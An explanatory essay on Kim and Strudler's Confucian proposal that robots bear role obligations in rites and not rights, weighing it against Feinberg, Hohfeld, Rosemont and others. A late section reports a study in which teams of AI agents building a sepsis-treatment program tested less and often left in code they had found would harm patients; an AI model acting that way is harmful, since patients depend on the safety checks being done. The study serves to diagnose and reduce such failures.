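# Kim and Strudler's "Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?": a Confucian alternative to robot rights

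## What is the proposal, and what debate does it answer?

In their 2023 article *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?*, the business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler argue that a robot can have moral status without having rights. Drawing on Confucianism, they propose that people treat robots as participants in rites. A rite is a shared, patterned activity in which each participant has a role that carries obligations, and it can be as simple as a handshake.

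Something has moral status if how others treat it matters for its own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a laptop doesn't. A right is more specific, and the kind that matters most here is the claim-right. If you hold a claim-right, someone else owes it to you to do something or not do it, as your neighbour owes it to you to stay out of your house. Kim and Strudler think a robot could one day have moral status and still hold no claim-rights.

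When they wrote the article, Kim taught business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University's Tepper School of Business, and Strudler taught legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School. It ran as a review article in the June 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, so they were writing more for computer scientists than for philosophers. Kim discusses it in a CACM video, *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites* (2023). Carnegie Mellon's press release, *Robots and Rights* (2023), credits the analysis to Kim alone, but SwissCognitive's *A Confucian Perspective on Human-Robot Interactions* (2023) makes clear that Strudler is a full co-author. Kim and Strudler had already written about ritual in *Workplace Civility* (2012), where they concluded that organisational life contains a broad range of morally important rituals and that managers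 should preserve many of them.

### From moral status to rights

Kim and Strudler accept that robots can have moral status and say they want to make sense of that claim, but they spend little time arguing for it. They criticize the step from "this robot counts morally" to "this robot should have rights," which they think writers on the subject take without noticing.

Kim and Strudler quote two writers as evidence. The first is David Gunkel, an American philosopher who has written on the question for more than a decade. Gunkel proposes asking about "machine moral patiency" instead of what robots may do. A moral patient is anything that others can wrong. He then restates his question as "Can and should social robots have rights?" The second, a writer on robot ethics, imagines that robots "might simply demand their rights" once they can ask why people treat them differently from other moral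 agents. Both writers begin with how people should treat a machine and end with rights, as though the two were one topic.

Two quotations are weak support for the claim that hardly anyone questions the link. Many people outside robot ethics do question it. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness and suffering they produce, have long counted the suffering of animals without basing their case on animal rights. But the claim is fair as a description of how people write about robots, because "robot rights" has become the standard name for whatever people might owe a robot. Kim and Strudler also mention the two precedents that writers usually cite, corporations (which have some constitutional rights in the United States) and laboratory animals (which the law protects from gratuitous use). They find both instructive, but deny that either shows robots should get the same treatment.

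### The robot-rights debate

Gunkel's own position is less definite than the quotation suggests. 王榭 (2026) summarizes Gunkel's 2017 paper *The Other Question* in *该不该给AI发身份证* ("Should AI be issued an identity card?"), an essay for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Gunkel starts from David Hume's point that no statement of fact implies a statement of value. Whether robots *can* have rights is a question of fact and whether they *should* is a question of value, so there are four possible combinations of answers, and Gunkel rejects all four. He then turns to the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom we have to respond to the other in front of us before we settle what it is, and ends by asking what something needs in order to appear to us as an "other". This makes him an odd example of a writer who slides from status to rights, since he spends the paper taking the question of rights apart.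 The philosopher Vincent Müller objected in 2021 that if a thing's standing depends on how people relate to it, a pencil that somebody cherishes would have moral status too. Kim and Strudler also tie a robot's standing to its relationships, so they need to answer this objection as well.

A more traditional approach bases a machine's rights on its own properties, such as consciousness or the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI that did not differ from human beings in any morally relevant way would deserve similar treatment, and that its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger. Gunkel objects that nobody has a clear definition of consciousness or a way to verify it from outside, so people who wait for proof are in effect choosing not to decide. This is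 a serious practical problem, but it does not show that the view is false, since rights might well depend on something that is very hard to detect.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, took the opposite side in her 2010 paper *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argued that people should own robots outright because people design their goals and behaviour, and that talking of robots as persons degrades actual persons. Gunkel replies that experiments show people empathising with robots whether or not anyone approves, and that a society which institutionalises slavery harms itself. Kim and Strudler agree with Bryson that robots should not get rights, but disagree with her about whether ownership settles how an owner may behave.

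Other critics think the whole discussion is a mistake. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*, deny that robots are "the kinds of things that could be granted rights in the first place", because robots are artefacts that come out of human life and mediate it. They also argue that the debate distracts from people the industry harms now, such as badly paid workers who label data for AI systems, and that comparing robots to slaves insults people who were enslaved. Later, with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, they added that the closest legal model for robot rights is corporate rights, which have mostly served the powerful.

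Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) make a recent version of this last criticism in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*. They argue that AI ethics gives disproportionate attention to hypothetical machine suffering and too little to already documented harms. Their examples include COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for criminal courts that wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and an Amazon recruiting system, since abandoned, that learned to mark down women's applications. They want these human cases to come first, though they don't want philosophers to stop asking about machine status. The same complaint can be made about Kim and Strudler's proposal, since a theory of how to treat robots as ritual partners takes up as much attention as a theory of robot rights.

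In law, the argument is mostly about who pays when something goes wrong. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", answerable for the damage they cause. The following year 156 experts from 14 countries wrote to the Commission to object. Critics feared that manufacturers would shift their own responsibility to the machines, and the proposal was not adopted. 王榭 reports a June 2026 count of at least nine American states that had proposed or passed laws denying AI legal personhood, along with an Ohio bill declaring that no AI system is conscious. Kim and Strudler mostly leave the law aside, but they do conclude that robots should receive legal role obligations and no rights. State legislators would welcome the denial of rights, but the obligations revive the worry about manufacturers, who would find it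 convenient to blame a robot that has them.

### *Li*, *ren* and the handshake

The Confucian word for a rite is *li*. According to Kim and Strudler, the Chinese character depicts vessels being arranged in a religious setting, but Confucian writers used the word far more widely, for gift-giving, friendship and forms of speech. In the paper *Confucian Role Ethics*, Rosemont counts greetings, sharing food, caring for the sick and saying goodbye as rites. He considers even saying "thank you" a small ritual and a small gift, because you are telling the other person that they have made a difference to your life.

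*Ren*, translated as humaneness, benevolence or goodness, is the central moral ideal of the tradition. Kim and Strudler trace the word to "two people", which fits the Confucian thought that nobody becomes fully human alone. In the *Analects*, his collected sayings, Confucius says that to practise *ren* is to subdue oneself and return to *li*. Good manners therefore matter morally, because a person becomes good largely by learning to carry out the rites well.

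Kim and Strudler use "rite" to mean a sequence of related acts that together have symbolic significance. A rite typically involves more than one agent. In performing it, the participants recognise the value of the event they are creating together and take a stance towards each other. A rites-bearer is an agent who observes rites.

Kim and Strudler take their example, a handshake, from the American philosopher Herbert Fingarette. I see you in the street, smile, walk over and put out my hand; you turn, smile back and raise yours. Nobody gives an order, and neither of us pulls the other's arm up and down. The handshake fits every part of the definition. Its acts come in sequence and need two people, they stand for something beyond the movement of hands, and by joining in we each treat the other as someone worth greeting. Building a machine that moves its arm at the right moment is easy. It is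 much harder to say whether a machine can recognise the value of the greeting or take a stance towards the person it greets, and the definition requires both.

Fingarette's *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred* (1972) is also the source of the idea that gives rites their moral weight. In the *Analects*, the disciple Zigong asks what sort of person he is, and Confucius calls him a jade sacrificial vessel. On the reading that Kim and Strudler adopt, such a vessel is sacred because of its part in the ceremony, not because it is useful, and people likewise acquire a sacred worth by taking part in the everyday ceremonies of human life. This changes what respect means. In the Western sense, as Kim and Strudler describe it, I respect you when I leave your reasonable choices alone and sometimes help you carry them out. In the Confucian sense, I respect you when I act in ways that show I value you as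 sacred because of your role in the rite.

Fingarette's view appeals to people who want to make room for robots because, if worth comes from having a part in the ceremony, perhaps we need not first prove what goes on inside the participant. But this may also be the weakest part of his account. *Principles, Virtues, or Detachment* (2022), a commentary on Karen Stohr's book *On Manners*, recommends his discussion of ritual but describes him as "in the grip of an unfortunate behaviorism", closer to Gilbert Ryle, who analysed the mind largely in terms of dispositions to behave, than to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. If Fingarette says too little about what participants think and feel, his account will make it seem easier for a robot to join a rite than it is.

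### Role-bearers, and other readings of Confucius

The contrast between rites-bearers and rights-bearers owes much to Henry Rosemont, who with Roger Ames developed the reading known as Confucian role ethics. In *Confucian Role Ethics*, Rosemont and Ames (2016) trace that reading to a paper Rosemont wrote in 1991 for a volume in Fingarette's honour, which contrasts "rights-bearing individuals" with "role-bearing persons". Rosemont imagines asking the ghost of Confucius "who am I?" and hearing that he is first of all the son of Henry Sr. and Sally, and also a husband, a father, a teacher of his students and a neighbour to his neighbours. On this view he *is* these roles taken together, with no separate self behind them to play them as an actor would. If he became a widower, he would literally become a different person. *Li* is the courtesy and custom through which people live out these relationships.

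Before Kim and Strudler criticized the inference from value to rights for robots, Rosemont had criticized it for human beings. He quotes the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, who argues that human beings have certain rights because they have inherent value. Rosemont replies that one could accept that human beings have inherent value without having any concept of rights, and that the early Confucians did. As evidence, he points out that classical Chinese has no word for "rights", "autonomy" or "choice". This evidence is weaker than he suggests, since people can express an idea without having a single word for it. But his logical point does not depend on the linguistic evidence. Werhane needs a further premise to get from value to rights, and so does anyone who makes the same argument for a robot.

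Rosemont also illustrates what rights leave out. He observes that 99 per cent of the time he can fully respect your civil and political rights simply by ignoring you, whereas shaking your hand requires him to pay attention to you. Yet he wrote this in a paper that defends human rights, including rights to education, work, health care and housing, and he thought people would be readier to honour these rights if they saw themselves as members of one community. So he did not treat roles as a reason to stop granting rights, at least to human beings. Kim and Strudler go further in the case of robots, proposing roles instead of rights.

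Role ethics is a disputed reading of Confucius. P. J. Ivanhoe, May Sim, Lee Yearley and Yu Jiyuan read Confucianism as a form of virtue ethics, in which the main question is what qualities of character a person should develop. Rosemont objected that someone can practise many of Aristotle's virtues alone, such as by refusing a third dessert, whereas Confucian cultivation always needs other people. But he allowed that he could have retitled his 2015 book *Against Individualism* to say that it rested on a "creative misreading" of the early texts. Other critics doubt that the rites can work outside their original setting. In *Confucian ritual and modern civility*, Møllgaard (2012) argues that the central values of Confucian ritual, deference, repayment and harmony, are incompatible with the freedom people exercise in modern civility. Kim and Strudler can set aside the question of what Confucius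 meant, since a misreading might still be a good theory of robots. Møllgaard's objection is harder to set aside, because Kim and Strudler recommend rites to people who live in modern societies.

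## How can a wrong involving a robot be explained without rights?

Even if rites can work in modern societies, Kim and Strudler still have to show that rites can explain wrongdoing. People often explain a wrong against someone as a violation of that person's rights. If robots have no rights, mistreating one is either wrong for some other reason or not wrong at all. Kim and Strudler look for that reason in what people and robots do together.

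### The vessel and the ballet

Kim and Strudler describe two kinds of respect, and people can fail to show each in a different way. If respecting you means leaving your choices alone, I fail to respect you by interfering with them. If it means valuing you for your part in a rite, as people value the jade vessel for its part in the ceremony, I can fail to respect you just by playing my own part badly.

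Kim and Strudler also use the example of a ballet. When each dancer performs her steps properly, the dance is beautiful, even if the individual dancers are not. If one dancer ignores her part, another can tell her she is getting it wrong and ask her to follow the choreography. The complaint rests on the value of the dance, so the second dancer doesn't have to say that anyone violated her rights. Kim and Strudler think the same is true of rites. When someone flouts a rite, others can criticize him because of the value people create by performing it together, without first having to find some moral property in each participant.

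This makes the account attractive for robots, since people disagree about what inner properties a robot could have. But the ballet example doesn't quite show what Kim and Strudler need. The beauty belongs to the dance, and by their own description the dancers may have none of it. Similarly, teamwork between a person and a robot could be valuable even if the robot had no moral status. The vessel is a better example because the vessel itself becomes sacred. However, a vessel has no obligations and can't do anything wrong. A rites-bearer needs both the kind of worth the vessel has and duties like a dancer's, and Kim and Strudler would need a further argument to show that these go together.

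### Feinberg's case for rights

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that people need rights to live with dignity. Kim and Strudler explain his view with a story in which Vik gratuitously humiliates his colleague Matt. A bystander can tell Vik that he did something wrong, but Matt can also complain that Vik did it *to him*. If Matt had only the bystander's complaint, Vik could admit that he had behaved badly and deny that Matt had any more reason to blame him than anyone else in the room, which would be absurd. On Feinberg's view, as Kim and Strudler present it, the only plausible explanation for Matt's special standing to complain is that Vik violated one of his claim-rights.

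Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, asks readers to imagine Nowheresville, where people are as kind as can be imagined but have no rights. He then adds duties to obey the law, give to charity and follow one's conscience. He also allows promises and marriages, but people owe the resulting obligations to God or a sovereign, never to each other. Drivers must stop at red lights, but they owe this to the law, and when two collide, neither has a grievance against the other.

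Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can say that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones (or someone acting for him) can claim it. Feinberg thinks that having rights lets people look each other in the eye as equals, and he suggests that human dignity "may simply be the recognizable capacity to assert claims." A later study, *Dignity and Rights*, also treats dignity and rights as interdependent, but adds that both need recognition from other people to become actual. On that view, rights-bearers are less solitary than Kim and Strudler imply when they contrast them with rites-bearers.

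### Ihara's basketball team

Kim and Strudler answer Feinberg with an example from the philosopher Craig Ihara's chapter "Are Individual Rights Necessary?" in Shun and Wong's *Confucian Ethics* (2004). In basketball, the point guard runs the offence and the centre scores from close to the basket. Suppose the centre is wide open and the guard doesn't pass to her. The guard has made a mistake, and if she keeps making it she is a bad point guard and will probably lose her place. Her teammates can complain that she is incompetent or selfish, though Ihara adds that team spirit should make them slow to criticize. Nobody says that the guard violated the centre's right to the ball. Kim and Strudler conclude that the complaint is the whole team's and that the centre has no special standing to make it.

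If Ihara describes the team correctly, he has answered part of Feinberg's argument. People in Nowheresville don't think of complaining when others treat them badly, but Ihara's players complain without appealing to anyone's rights.

But even the complaint about a missed pass is a little less equally shared than Kim and Strudler make it sound. They write that any teammate could say "you should've passed me the ball if you wanted to win the game." Only the centre can say "me", because she was standing under the basket. The others would have to say that the guard should have passed *her* the ball.

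### Kicking Atlas

Atlas is a six-foot humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics presented as capable of search and rescue. A company video showed employees kicking it, hitting it with a hockey stick and pushing it with a heavy ball, and people began to argue about how humans should treat robots. If you think of Atlas as property, like a laptop, then an owner who kicks it and harms nobody else is being stupid but isn't doing anything wrong.

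Kim and Strudler ask you to imagine that you are an engineer developing Atlas, a robot that would be a first responder in a disaster at a nuclear power plant. You are rehearsing for such a disaster, and you and Atlas share the objective of finding out whether it can do the job. That objective gives each of you a part to play, with its own obligations. If you recklessly put Atlas in danger and so put the project at risk, a defender of robot rights could say that you violated Atlas's right to safety. Kim and Strudler say that you failed to do your part, like the guard who didn't pass, and that this is enough to make you blameworthy.

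Letting her team down is enough to explain why the engineer is to blame, but it doesn't show that Atlas matters for its own sake. An engineer who recklessly endangered an expensive telescope would let her team down in the same way, and nobody thinks a telescope has moral status. Feinberg mentions a simpler explanation. You can have a duty to treat somebody's property well, but you owe that duty to the owner, not to the property. On this reading, the engineer wrongs Boston Dynamics and perhaps her colleagues. Kim and Strudler need to show that the recklessness is also bad for Atlas.

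Kim and Strudler try to explain the wrong by asking what a good life would be for each member of the team. Kicking Atlas to test its stability may be acceptable, at least up to a point. A robot that falls over easily is no use in a wrecked power plant, so the kick serves the project. It is also likely to be consistent with a good life for Atlas, because Atlas exists to extend what human beings can do. But Kim and Strudler say that kicking it for fun would corrupt your character, and you need a good character to live a good life.

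Two kicks of the same force can differ morally because one is part of the work of testing Atlas and the other isn't. A simple right against being kicked would forbid both unless it included an exception for tests, so the role account does better here. But Kim and Strudler's reason against kicking for fun is about the person who kicks. If that is the only reason, Atlas has no more moral status than a doll that a child enjoys pulling apart. They could add that a pointless kick is bad for Atlas too, since it may damage the robot without making it better at helping anyone. Even then, what is good for Atlas would depend on what people want from it. Kim and Strudler accept this for now, saying that any idea of a robot's good life "can only be human dependent", and they leave the details to robot ethics.

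Their other example, a hypothetical AI-powered sex robot, shows how much they leave open. Whether using one is acceptable depends, they say, on whether the interaction helps the person and the robot live good lives. The manufacturer wants profit and the buyer may want as much pleasure as possible, but neither alone gets to decide what a good life for the robot is. Kim and Strudler say the right conception should be neither needlessly paternalistic nor purely subjective, and that society should ask what the robot is for.

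Kim and Strudler don't reach a verdict, and it is hard to see how they could. A company could build a robot for people to beat. If a robot lives well by serving its purpose, then being beaten is good for this one. If the purpose is wrong, that needs an explanation, which the robot's role can't provide because the role comes from the purpose.

### Obligations "to one another"

Kim and Strudler write that participants in a rite "owe role obligations to one another." This wording may reintroduce rights. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four things that lawyers call "a right", one of which is a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* describes his analysis as by far the most widely followed. According to another entry in the encyclopedia, one party has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty *to* that party to do it.

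If the engineer in the rehearsal owes it to Atlas not to endanger it recklessly, then under Hohfeld's rule Atlas has a claim-right that she not do so. Kim and Strudler would then only have renamed the right. Hohfeld wasn't writing about robots, but his analysis applies to any duty owed to another.

Kim and Strudler could deny that every duty to someone gives that person a claim, as some theorists do, according to Hedahl's *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*. You might owe it to a former student to write her a letter of recommendation, or to a friend to help her move after she helped you, though neither has a claim against you. Gratitude is the best-known example. According to *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?*, philosophers generally agree that you owe gratitude to a benefactor and the benefactor has no right to it, and they find this combination puzzling.

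Gratitude is a promising model for rites, because saying "thank you" is itself a small rite, and thanks, like a handshake, are worth less if you had to demand them. But when safety is at stake, a warning to stop swinging a steel beam is no less valuable for being a demand. This reply therefore explains courtesies better than it explains the engineer's recklessness.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert would reject the reply entirely. In *Rights and Demands* (2025), she treats my duty to you as equivalent to your standing to demand that I act. She thinks this standing comes from joint commitments, which people make when they do things together. If she is right, we should expect to find rights within a team, and basketball is a bad example for Kim and Strudler. They can fairly answer that she uses "duty to you" in a special sense and that, as she says, most rights theorists start from other ideas.

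I think they would do better to drop the words "to one another".

Feinberg's discussion of charity shows how Kim and Strudler could explain the wrong without claim-rights. I have a duty to give to some people in need, but none of them can claim my money as their due. I still give it for their sake, and they certainly have moral status. In the same way, the engineer could have a duty to protect Atlas for its own sake and owe that duty to her team. This position is coherent, and it gives Atlas moral status without claim-rights, as Kim and Strudler wanted. The comparison is limited, because people in need have many other rights and Atlas would have none. The position also gives up the idea that the participants owe each other something, which was part of the appeal of rites.

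### What Matt would lose

A missed pass loses points for the whole team, so it makes sense that the whole team can complain. But when Matt is humiliated, he is the one who suffers, and some of his colleagues may not even mind. Kim and Strudler use his case to show why people believe in special standing, but then move on to basketball and don't return to him.

*Directed Duties and Moral Repair* explains what Matt would lose if Vik owed no duty to Matt himself. When you fail in a duty you owe to someone, that person is the one who should receive your apology and any redress, and who can forgive you. Without such duties, people would lose the form of repair that comes closest to undoing the wrong.

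Feinberg has a similar example about two small brothers. Billy kicks Bobby, and their father punishes him. Billy is happy to apologise to his father, whose affection he wants back, but he hates apologising to Bobby, because that would mean admitting Bobby is someone he can wrong. If Vik apologised to the whole office for spoiling the atmosphere but not to Matt, he would likewise be failing to acknowledge that he had wronged Matt.

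The best reply for Kim and Strudler is that an apology is also a rite, in which the wrongdoer's role is to apologise and the victim's is to accept or refuse. Similarly, a basketball player fouled while shooting normally takes the free throws herself, although the points go to her team. The rules give her this role because of what the defender did to her. So a theory of roles can allow for the victim's special standing, as long as Kim and Strudler stop denying it. A rights theorist will say that the player simply has a right to her free throws, and it is hard to show that this is wrong.

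In earlier work, Strudler was more willing to grant rights to people like Matt. In *Confucian Skepticism about Workplace Rights* (2008), he found Confucian doubts about rights more formidable than liberals had recognised, but still tried to defuse them for the workplace. Adam Bailey objected that Confucians who reject rights should live by their ideal of community even where nobody has achieved it yet. In their exchange, *The Confucian Critique of Rights-Based Business Ethics* (2011), Strudler answered that a Confucian can invoke rights in limited contexts while still seeing moral problems with them. If Matt's office is one of those contexts, Kim and Strudler need to explain why a robot working there could never have rights too.

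None of this matters much for Atlas today, since nobody has reason to think that it feels humiliated or could forgive anyone. But a robot that could resent a kick and forgive the person responsible would be in Matt's position, and it would have a much better case for moral status than Atlas does. Kim and Strudler's explanation therefore works best for robots like Atlas, whose treatment matters least.

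### Bad rites

Suppose the engineers end every week by lining up, taking turns to knock Atlas over with a hockey stick, and cheering. Like those of a rite, these acts come in sequence, involve several people, and symbolise who is in charge. If taking part in a rite were all that mattered, an engineer who refused her turn would be the one at fault.

In 2012 Kim and Strudler advised managers to preserve many workplace rituals, but managers also need a way to tell which ones to drop. At a mortgage lender, for example, staff might ring a bell and applaud whenever one of them sells a loan that will ruin the customer. One could sensibly say that this ritual shows nobody any respect, but something other than the ritual has to make it bad, most obviously the harm to borrowers or the violation of their rights. You can object to either without knowing anything about rites.

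Kim and Strudler can reply that every moral theory needs some way to criticize the practices it starts from. Rights theorists don't accept every claim. Feinberg counts a claim as a right only if rules or moral principles require others to recognise it as valid, so he also relies on a standard beyond the act of claiming. Confucians can appeal to *ren* and say that a ceremony of contempt isn't humane. But they have to be careful, because Confucius also says that people practise *ren* by returning to *li*. If *ren* consists in following the rites, they can't use it to decide which rites to abandon.

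The 2023 article offers a more definite test. Role obligations must fit the team's purpose, and that purpose must include a flourishing life for the human and the robot together. The engineers' custom probably fails the test for the engineers, since it teaches them to enjoy cruelty. Whether it also fails for the robot depends on what a flourishing life for Atlas would be, which Kim and Strudler haven't said.

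## Can a robot take part in a rite?

When Kim and Strudler describe a human and a robot flourishing together, they assume the robot can be a member of the team. They admit that no robot of 2023 could be one in the full sense. To take part in a Confucian rite, a robot would have to understand the social meaning of what it does, respect the moral standing of others, and have genuine feelings towards them and show those feelings at the right moments. Kim and Strudler see no reason to think existing robots have the mental and emotional capacities for this. They claim only that later robots could come "close enough".

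The concession affects Kim and Strudler's main example, the rehearsal, in which they call both the engineer and Atlas rites-bearers. If Atlas can't recognise the value of anything, it isn't a rites-bearer by their definition, and the rehearsal can only illustrate how people should treat some future robot.

Whether such a robot is possible depends on what a mind is. Kim and Strudler give one answer for readers who accept functionalism and another for readers who think a mind must be conscious. They call the functionalist answer compelling and the other exploratory.

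### The functionalist answer

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, whether it occurs in neurons or silicon chips. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes you wince and want it to stop. Respect might be the state that makes you listen when someone speaks, hesitate before insulting him and feel bad if you do. Kim and Strudler conclude that if a robot's behaviour and inferences become similar enough to ours, a functionalist has no reason to deny that it can take part in rites.

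This mostly follows, but "similar enough" must include the robot's internal processes as well as its behavior. A machine could give perfectly polite replies by looking each one up in an enormous table, and a functionalist wouldn't have to accept that it respects anyone.

A bigger difficulty is that, if functionalism is true, a robot with the right internal states could feel respect, but it could also feel humiliated and resentful, as Matt does. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument for treating it like a human being would then apply. So the robots that can take part in rites would also be the hardest ones to deny rights to.

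### Mountains and machines in our image

Many philosophers reject functionalism because they think a description of causes and effects leaves out what it is like to be happy or in pain. They don't assume that robots will ever be conscious. Kim and Strudler answer that people in Japan respect mountains, try to preserve them for their own sake and widely think it wrong to develop them for profit. If a mountain can have an elevated or even sacred status without being conscious, perhaps a robot can too.

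The example shows that people can treat an unconscious thing as sacred, but not that the thing can take part in a rite, because a mountain takes no stance towards the people who climb it. The mountain is like the jade vessel, which has a place in the ceremony but doesn't perform it. Kim and Strudler say that people could treat robots as having the status they need for participation, but a child who pours tea for a doll also treats it as a guest, and that doesn't make the doll a participant.

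Kim and Strudler argue that people should treat robots this way because they make robots in their own image, and so degrade themselves if they treat robots without respect. A sceptic could say that consciousness is our essence, so an unconscious robot isn't in our image. Kim and Strudler reply that resemblance comes in degrees. They offer what they call a dangerous analogy: many religions teach that God made people in his image and cares about them for that reason, although people resemble God very little.

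This gives people a reason to treat robots well, but that reason may have nothing to do with what happens to the robot, as with the reason against kicking Atlas for fun. If I spit on a photograph of my grandmother, I show contempt for her and perhaps become a worse person, yet the photograph has no moral status. Immanuel Kant similarly held that a man who shoots his old dog damages the humanity in himself but fails in no duty to the dog. Kim and Strudler want more than this, but the religious analogy doesn't help them, because believers think that people can suffer and rejoice, which gives God something to care about besides the likeness.

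Mountains are a better example for them, since people preserve a mountain for its own sake. But a mountain looks nothing like a human being, so its status can't come from resemblance. If its status comes from how people treat it, Müller can ask again about the pencil that somebody cherishes. Kim and Strudler could answer that one person's affection is different from a practice a whole culture has kept up for centuries. That would exclude the pencil, but also robots for a long time to come.

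### The village goody man

In the *Analects*, Confucius condemns the "village goody man", who seems good to everyone around him, and calls him a thief of virtue. A critic could say that a robot without inner feeling would be no better. Kim and Strudler agree that the man is troubling, but they think this is less because he lacks feeling than because he hypocritically pretends to have it. They write that "our robots need not do that."

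This reply works well for Atlas, which could carry a steel beam without pretending to care about anyone, but less well for chatbots. A chatbot that has learned from human writing will readily tell a bereaved user that it is sorry for her loss. If it feels nothing and she takes it literally, it has misrepresented itself in the way Kim and Strudler find objectionable. They could say that hypocrisy requires an intention to deceive, which a machine without an inner life wouldn't have, but then the people who designed it to sound sorry may be the hypocrites.

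Developers can train a chatbot to be more careful. According to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives itself a 15 to 20 per cent probability of being conscious. An answer like this is not a claim to a rich inner life, but it is still weak evidence about consciousness because the model learned to talk about the subject from people.

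Honesty also keeps a robot out of rites that consist largely of expressing feeling. A robot that never says it is sorry might manage a handshake, but it can't offer condolences. Kim and Strudler could reply that condolences are a formula, and that nobody accuses a distant colleague of lying when he offers them at a funeral. But Confucius was stricter, and says elsewhere in the *Analects* that he can't bear to watch people perform rites without reverence or mourn without grief. He would therefore object to an unfeeling robot at a funeral even if it deceived nobody.

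### From humans to agents

In *Workplace Civility*, Kim and Strudler wrote that "humans may be sacred when they observe rituals". In 2023 they wrote that a rite typically involves more than one *agent*, a term that, unlike "humans", could include robots.

Widening the account isn't evidence that robots belong in rites, though it is a reasonable way to fit a new case. In 2012 Kim and Strudler were writing about offices, where the participants were all human. Computer scientists also use "agent" for any program that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which could include one that turns on the heating, but the rest of the 2023 definition is much more demanding.

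The word "typically" matters too, because it allows a rite with only one agent. When a woman buries her dog, only she performs the rite. Kim and Strudler mention funerals for pets, which they think imply that the animals have some sort of status. People could give robots a place in their rites in the same way, long before any robot could perform one. This theory would be more modest and wouldn't depend on functionalism. But the robots would have no obligations, and Kim and Strudler want them to have some.

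### Suffering without rites

An AI system that runs the pumps at a waterworks might be able to suffer but have no idea that other people exist, so it couldn't greet, thank or apologise to anyone. In 2012 Kim and Strudler treated beings that can suffer but can't take part in rituals as objects of compassion rather than respect. This position is sensible, because we can have a reason not to hurt a mouse without respecting it as a partner in a ceremony.

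A pump controller that could suffer would matter for its own sake even if it took part in no rite, and a suffering robot that shakes hands would matter for the same reason. Rites therefore aren't the only source of moral status. Kim and Strudler don't discuss compassion in the 2023 article, so a reader could conclude that a machine outside every rite doesn't count. That would be a serious mistake if machines can suffer, because a great deal of software never takes part in a rite.

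### The neuro-symbolic prediction

Kim and Strudler also predict what kind of machine could become a rites-bearer. Most current AI uses neural networks, which learn associations from large amounts of data, while older, symbolic AI follows explicit rules. Kim and Strudler compare neural networks to fast, intuitive thinking and symbolic AI to slow, deliberate reasoning. They think of role obligations as a set of general rules, so they conclude that a robot would need symbolic AI to understand them, and that robots can't be rites-bearers until they are "highly neuro-symbolic".

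Language models now take on roles without anyone writing such rules. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built teams of AI agents and gave each agent its responsibilities in ordinary English. One agent managed the project and divided up the work, while others wrote or reviewed the code. These agents also run programs, so you could call the whole system a hybrid, but the language model interprets the role. The prediction therefore looks wrong about role obligations.

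The prediction about rites is harder to check, because an agent can do a manager's job without seeing any value in working together. *AI & Humans* (2026), an essay on managing mixed teams of people and AI agents, cautions against reading too much into the resemblance between groups of agents and human teams, which may exist because developers take inspiration from people when they design these groups.

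In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Brian Earp and colleagues argue, without relying on rites, that how an AI should behave depends on its role, such as tutor, therapist or romantic partner. They also ask how far an AI can fill such a role if it has no conscious experience and never gets tired. You can agree that an AI tutor should do what a good tutor does without deciding whether a lesson is a rite or whether the tutor has moral status.

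### Roles in a team of AI agents

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams met business goals better but kept less closely to the values that developers train into each model. Srinivasan and colleagues then looked for the cause.

In one of their tasks, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 each, that averages $1,080 per patient across all 100.

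With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs written by a team of one manager and eight coders caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. They tested the complete program less often, and when they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents did better by an average of 24 points, which fell to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models tested, labelled these behaviours and had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it reported.

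Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked on three of the five models. The most reliable remedy was to have a safety lead and a manager who wrote a safety document for the whole team. In a second task, a news recommender, this combination brought teams close to the single agent on all but one model, though diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

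A Confucian could find this somewhat encouraging, because a specific role did more than a general duty. But narrow roles were also part of the problem, since each coder could do its job while nobody looked after the patients. Kim and Strudler say that role obligations must serve the purpose of the whole team, and these agents needed somebody whose role was to ensure that they did. The study doesn't directly test Kim and Strudler's thesis, however. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how instructions change what Claude models produce, not whether the agents were taking part in a rite or had any moral status.

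### Robots that appeal to roles

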